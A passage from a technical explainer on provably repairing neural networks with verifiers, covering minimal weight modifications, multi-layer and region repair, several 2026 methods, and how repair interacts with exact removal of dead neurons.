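Simplification removes dead neurons without changing the network's function, so it preserves every mistake the original network made. If an ACAS Xu network gives dangerous advice in some situation, the simplified version gives the same advice. Repair instead changes the function where it is wrong, while keeping the same layers and neurons.

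Removing neurons and repairing a network can use the same verifier. NNSimplify uses Marabou to remove neurons. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020), which Guy Katz also co-wrote, uses it for repair.

### Finding the smallest repair

Retraining can correct a mistake, but it can also change behavior that was fine before. Goldberger and colleagues instead look for the smallest change to the weights that corrects a given list of inputs. If θ stands for the weights, S for the finite set of faulty inputs and δ for the change, the minimal repair problem is:

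minimize ‖δ‖, such that the network with weights θ + δ gives the correct label for every input in S.

The size ‖δ‖ can be the total of all the weight changes (the L1 norm) or the largest change to any one weight (the L∞ norm).

A verifier normally takes the weights as fixed and searches over inputs. Here the inputs are known and the weight changes are the unknowns, so the two swap roles. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and the faulty input is (3, 4). If a and b are the unknown changes to its two weights, the neuron outputs

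ReLU(3(1 + a) + 4(−2 + b)) = ReLU(3a + 4b − 5).

This is an ordinary neuron with inputs a and b, weights 3 and 4, and a bias of −5. The later layers stay the same, so the result is a network whose inputs are weight changes, and Marabou can search it like any other network.

The verifier checks whether any changes between −d and d give the faulty input its correct label. It returns such changes if the answer is SAT, while UNSAT means that no changes that small will work. Repeating the query with larger and smaller values of d narrows down the smallest d that works. Each extra faulty input adds another copy of the network to the query, which quickly makes it harder to solve.

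Unlike deleting a neuron, repairing a network relies on a SAT answer, so anyone can check the repair by running the repaired network on the inputs in S. An error in the verifier could make the repair larger than necessary, but this check would still reveal a failed repair.

The repair method changes only one layer at a time. If weights in two successive layers could both vary, the formula would multiply unknowns together, which Marabou's linear equations cannot express. The output layer is the easiest to change because the hidden neurons' values are then fixed numbers, so minimizing the largest weight change becomes a linear program.

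### A worked example with one and two layers

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method to several layers. Their toy network has one input, three hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no biases. For the input x = 1, the values in successive layers are:

(1, 1) → (0.01, 100) → (10, 1) → (11, −11)

The first output is higher, so the network chooses label 1. Suppose label 2 is correct and should win by at least 0.1. Call the two neurons in the last hidden layer A and B, with values 10 and 1. The outputs are A + B and −A − B. Three possible repairs are:

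| Weights changed | Total change | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| From A to output 1: 1 → −1.21 | 2.21 | (−11.1, −11) |
| Into the neuron with value 0.01: 0.01 → 0; from B to output 2: −1 → 1.1 | 2.11 | (1, 1.1) |
| Into the neuron with value 0.01: 0.01 → 0.05; from A to output 1: 1 → −1.042 | 2.082 | (−51.1, −51) |

The first row is the smallest repair within one layer. The second is Refaeli and Katz's two-layer repair. It requires a smaller change because the network multiplies the value 0.01 by 1,000 to produce A, so changing one weight by 0.01 is enough to switch A off.

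Refaeli and Katz note that their repair may not be the smallest possible, and the repair in the third row is smaller. It has the smallest weight change but moves the first output furthest, from 11 to −51.1, so the size of a weight change is a poor measure of how much the network's behavior changes.

All three repairs also change the label of every other positive input. The network has no biases, so multiplying x by a positive number multiplies every value in the network by that number, and all positive inputs get the same label. If label 1 was correct for x = 2, each repair introduces a new mistake.

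Refaeli and Katz's tool, 3M-DNN, finds such repairs by choosing new values for a hidden layer, here (0, 100) instead of (0.01, 100). It then solves two single-layer problems, one to make the front part of the network produce the new values and one to make the back part turn them into the correct label. There are infinitely many values to try, so the tool searches until its time runs out and returns the best repair it has found, which is correct on S but may not be minimal.

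Changing two layers was barely better than changing only the output layer. Refaeli and Katz ran 2,000 single-image repairs on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 20 neurons. The largest weight change averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with the output layer alone, and accuracy after repair averaged 93.97% and 93.94%, respectively. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer method took longer. A single trial with three layers needed a much larger change, 0.25, and left the network with 88.6% accuracy.

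### What happens to the other inputs?

A minimal repair guarantees correct answers only on S. Keeping δ small is meant to preserve the network's behavior elsewhere, but doesn't guarantee it. Lahav and Katz can bound how much their approximate deletions change the outputs over the whole domain, whereas a minimal repair comes with no such bound.

Goldberger and colleagues' own experiment on watermarks illustrates the risk. A watermark is a secret input with a deliberately odd label, which lets a vendor recognize its network. They trained an MNIST network with 150 hidden neurons and 100 watermarks, then computed the smallest change to the output layer that would make it give a different label to some of them. The accuracy on ordinary digits afterwards was:

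| Watermarks targeted | What the repair minimizes | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | Largest change | 87% | 86% |
| 1 | Total change | 94% | 56% |
| 5 | Largest change | 59% | 47% |
| 5 | Total change | 86% | 51% |
| 100 | Largest change | 5% | 5% |

Changing the label of a single input in the least invasive way therefore lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on average under one measure, and by up to 41 points under the other. In one test, a change aimed at five watermarks removed 80 of them. Watermarks may be unusually hard to change, since the network was deliberately trained to give them fixed labels. But Refaeli and Katz also found that correcting one ordinary image could reduce a network's accuracy to about 59%.

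Goldberger and colleagues alternate between repair and verification to repair a network for more than a fixed list of inputs. The verifier searches for an input that violates a safety property, and the tool adds that input to S and repairs the network again. The loop ends when the verifier finds no more violations, so the final network satisfies the property on every input the property covers. No smaller change to that layer could achieve this, because any network that satisfies the property must also be correct on S.

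They tried repairing an ACAS Xu network that sometimes advised a strong turn where the property allows only a weak turn or none. Each repair changed only one or two weights, by about 0.003 or less. After several days the verifier was still checking the third repair, and they stopped it. The violations it had found were far apart, which suggests that the fault was not confined to one small region.

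### Repairing whole regions

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a way to repair a network's behavior on infinitely many inputs at once. A weight in a ReLU network helps determine which neurons are active and also scales the values they pass on. The method separates these effects by using the original network to determine which neurons are active and a copy to compute the output with those settings.

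Changing only the second copy's weights leaves the settings the same, and the output then varies linearly with the weights in any one layer. A linear program can therefore find the smallest repair to that layer or prove that none exists. It can also minimize the total change using extra variables, which Goldberger and colleagues had ruled out.

The fixed settings also make it possible to cover whole regions. They divide the input space into pieces on which the network is linear. A linear function stays within given limits on a whole piece if it stays within them at the corners.

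In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network is linear from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5, so it is enough to check the output at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The original outputs at these points are −0.5, −1 and −1. Changing one weight by 0.2 makes them −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which repairs the network over the entire interval.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on the same ACAS Xu network as Goldberger and colleagues. They repaired ten flat, two-dimensional slices of the input space in 21.2 seconds, using over 150,000 corner points. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside those slices. It introduced no mistakes on 5,466 inputs that had been correct before, while ordinary fine-tuning introduced 650.

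Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast this with the three points that Goldberger and colleagues repaired in several days. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the earlier attempt stalled while verifying the property over its full five-dimensional region. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not attempt that verification, because computing the linear pieces was practical only in one or two dimensions. Ten flat slices have no volume in a five-dimensional region, and the repaired network still breaks the property, with 290 violations remaining.

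### Repair methods in 2026

Recent methods extend the guarantees to larger models and other kinds of requirement. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs BERT and DistilBERT, two language models that classify text. It takes one list of inputs to correct and another of inputs whose labels must not change. It approximates the effect of a weight change as linear, solves for a repair, and repeats until the model gets every input on the first list right. In each of four tests, it corrected all the faulty inputs (between 47 and 108) and preserved the labels of all the inputs on the second list (200 or 800).

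Inputs on neither list had no such protection. Hsu and colleagues checked 500 or 2,000 further inputs that the model had classified correctly just before the repair, and the repaired model misclassified 7–16% of them. When they left out the list of inputs to preserve, accuracy on these further inputs fell to nearly zero. However, accuracy on new adversarial texts rose from 22–39% to 44–69%.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method which guarantees that, for each of 100 chosen people, changing attributes such as gender, race or age does not change the prediction. In some tests, the guarantee also allows for small changes to another attribute. The method first retrains the earlier layers to reduce unfairness, then uses MILP to find a small change to the last layer that makes the guarantee hold. On networks for four tabular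 datasets, the share of all records with unfair predictions fell on average from 10.56% to 0.43%, and accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair controllers whose mistakes may cause a collision only several steps later. Their method works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and choose one action per cell. It changes the action in selected cells until a verifier can prove the whole system safe, and leaves the other cells unchanged.

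They repaired five cruise-control controllers in about 19 seconds each, with a proof that the car never hits the one in front. In a docking task, one repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Of the three methods, this one protects existing behavior most strongly, but it adds circuitry to the controller, so it changes the structure as well as the function. The tests covered only systems with few dimensions.

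### Combining repair and simplification

Suppose an engineer has proved that some neurons are dead and then repairs the network by changing the weights into hidden layer k. Neurons in earlier layers compute the same values as before, so the proofs about them still hold. Neurons in layer k or later may now fire, so the engineer has to redo the proofs about those. For example, ReLU(x − 2) is dead for x between 0 and 1, but if a repair raises the weight on x from 1 to 4, the neuron outputs 2 at x = 1.

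A quick calculation can sometimes replace a new query. Suppose a verifier has proved that the pre-activation of a neuron in layer k stays below −0.01. If the repair changes the neuron's incoming weights by 0.004 in total, and no incoming value exceeds 2, the pre-activation rises by at most 0.008. It therefore stays below −0.002, and the neuron is still dead.

Repairs to the output layer don't affect any hidden neuron, so every proof still holds. Dead neurons also stay dead under Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, whichever layer it changes, because the original weights still determine which neurons are active.

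A repair can also create dead neurons. In Refaeli and Katz's two-layer repair, changing the weight of 0.01 to 0 makes the neuron with that weight and A output zero for every input, so both could be deleted. The stricter query z ≥ 0 would miss them, as it misses v₄ in the earlier toy network.

The best order for simplifying and repairing a network depends on which layer needs repair. If it is the output layer, simplifying first is safe, because deleting neurons that are exactly dead doesn't rule out any useful repair. It also makes each round of verification somewhat easier. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that pruning neurons let verifiers handle some networks whose unpruned versions they had mostly failed to verify within 10 minutes, although it used ordinary pruning rather than exact deletion.

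When the repair changes an earlier layer, it makes more sense to repair the network before simplifying it. The smallest repair might work by making a dead neuron active again, which is impossible if Gokulanathan and colleagues' procedure has already deleted that neuron. Repairing first also avoids having to prove the same neurons dead twice.

No published work appears to combine exact simplification with provable repair. The closest is probably *NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020), which presents an early prototype of a tool meant to combine learning, verification and repair, and lists pruning among its topics.
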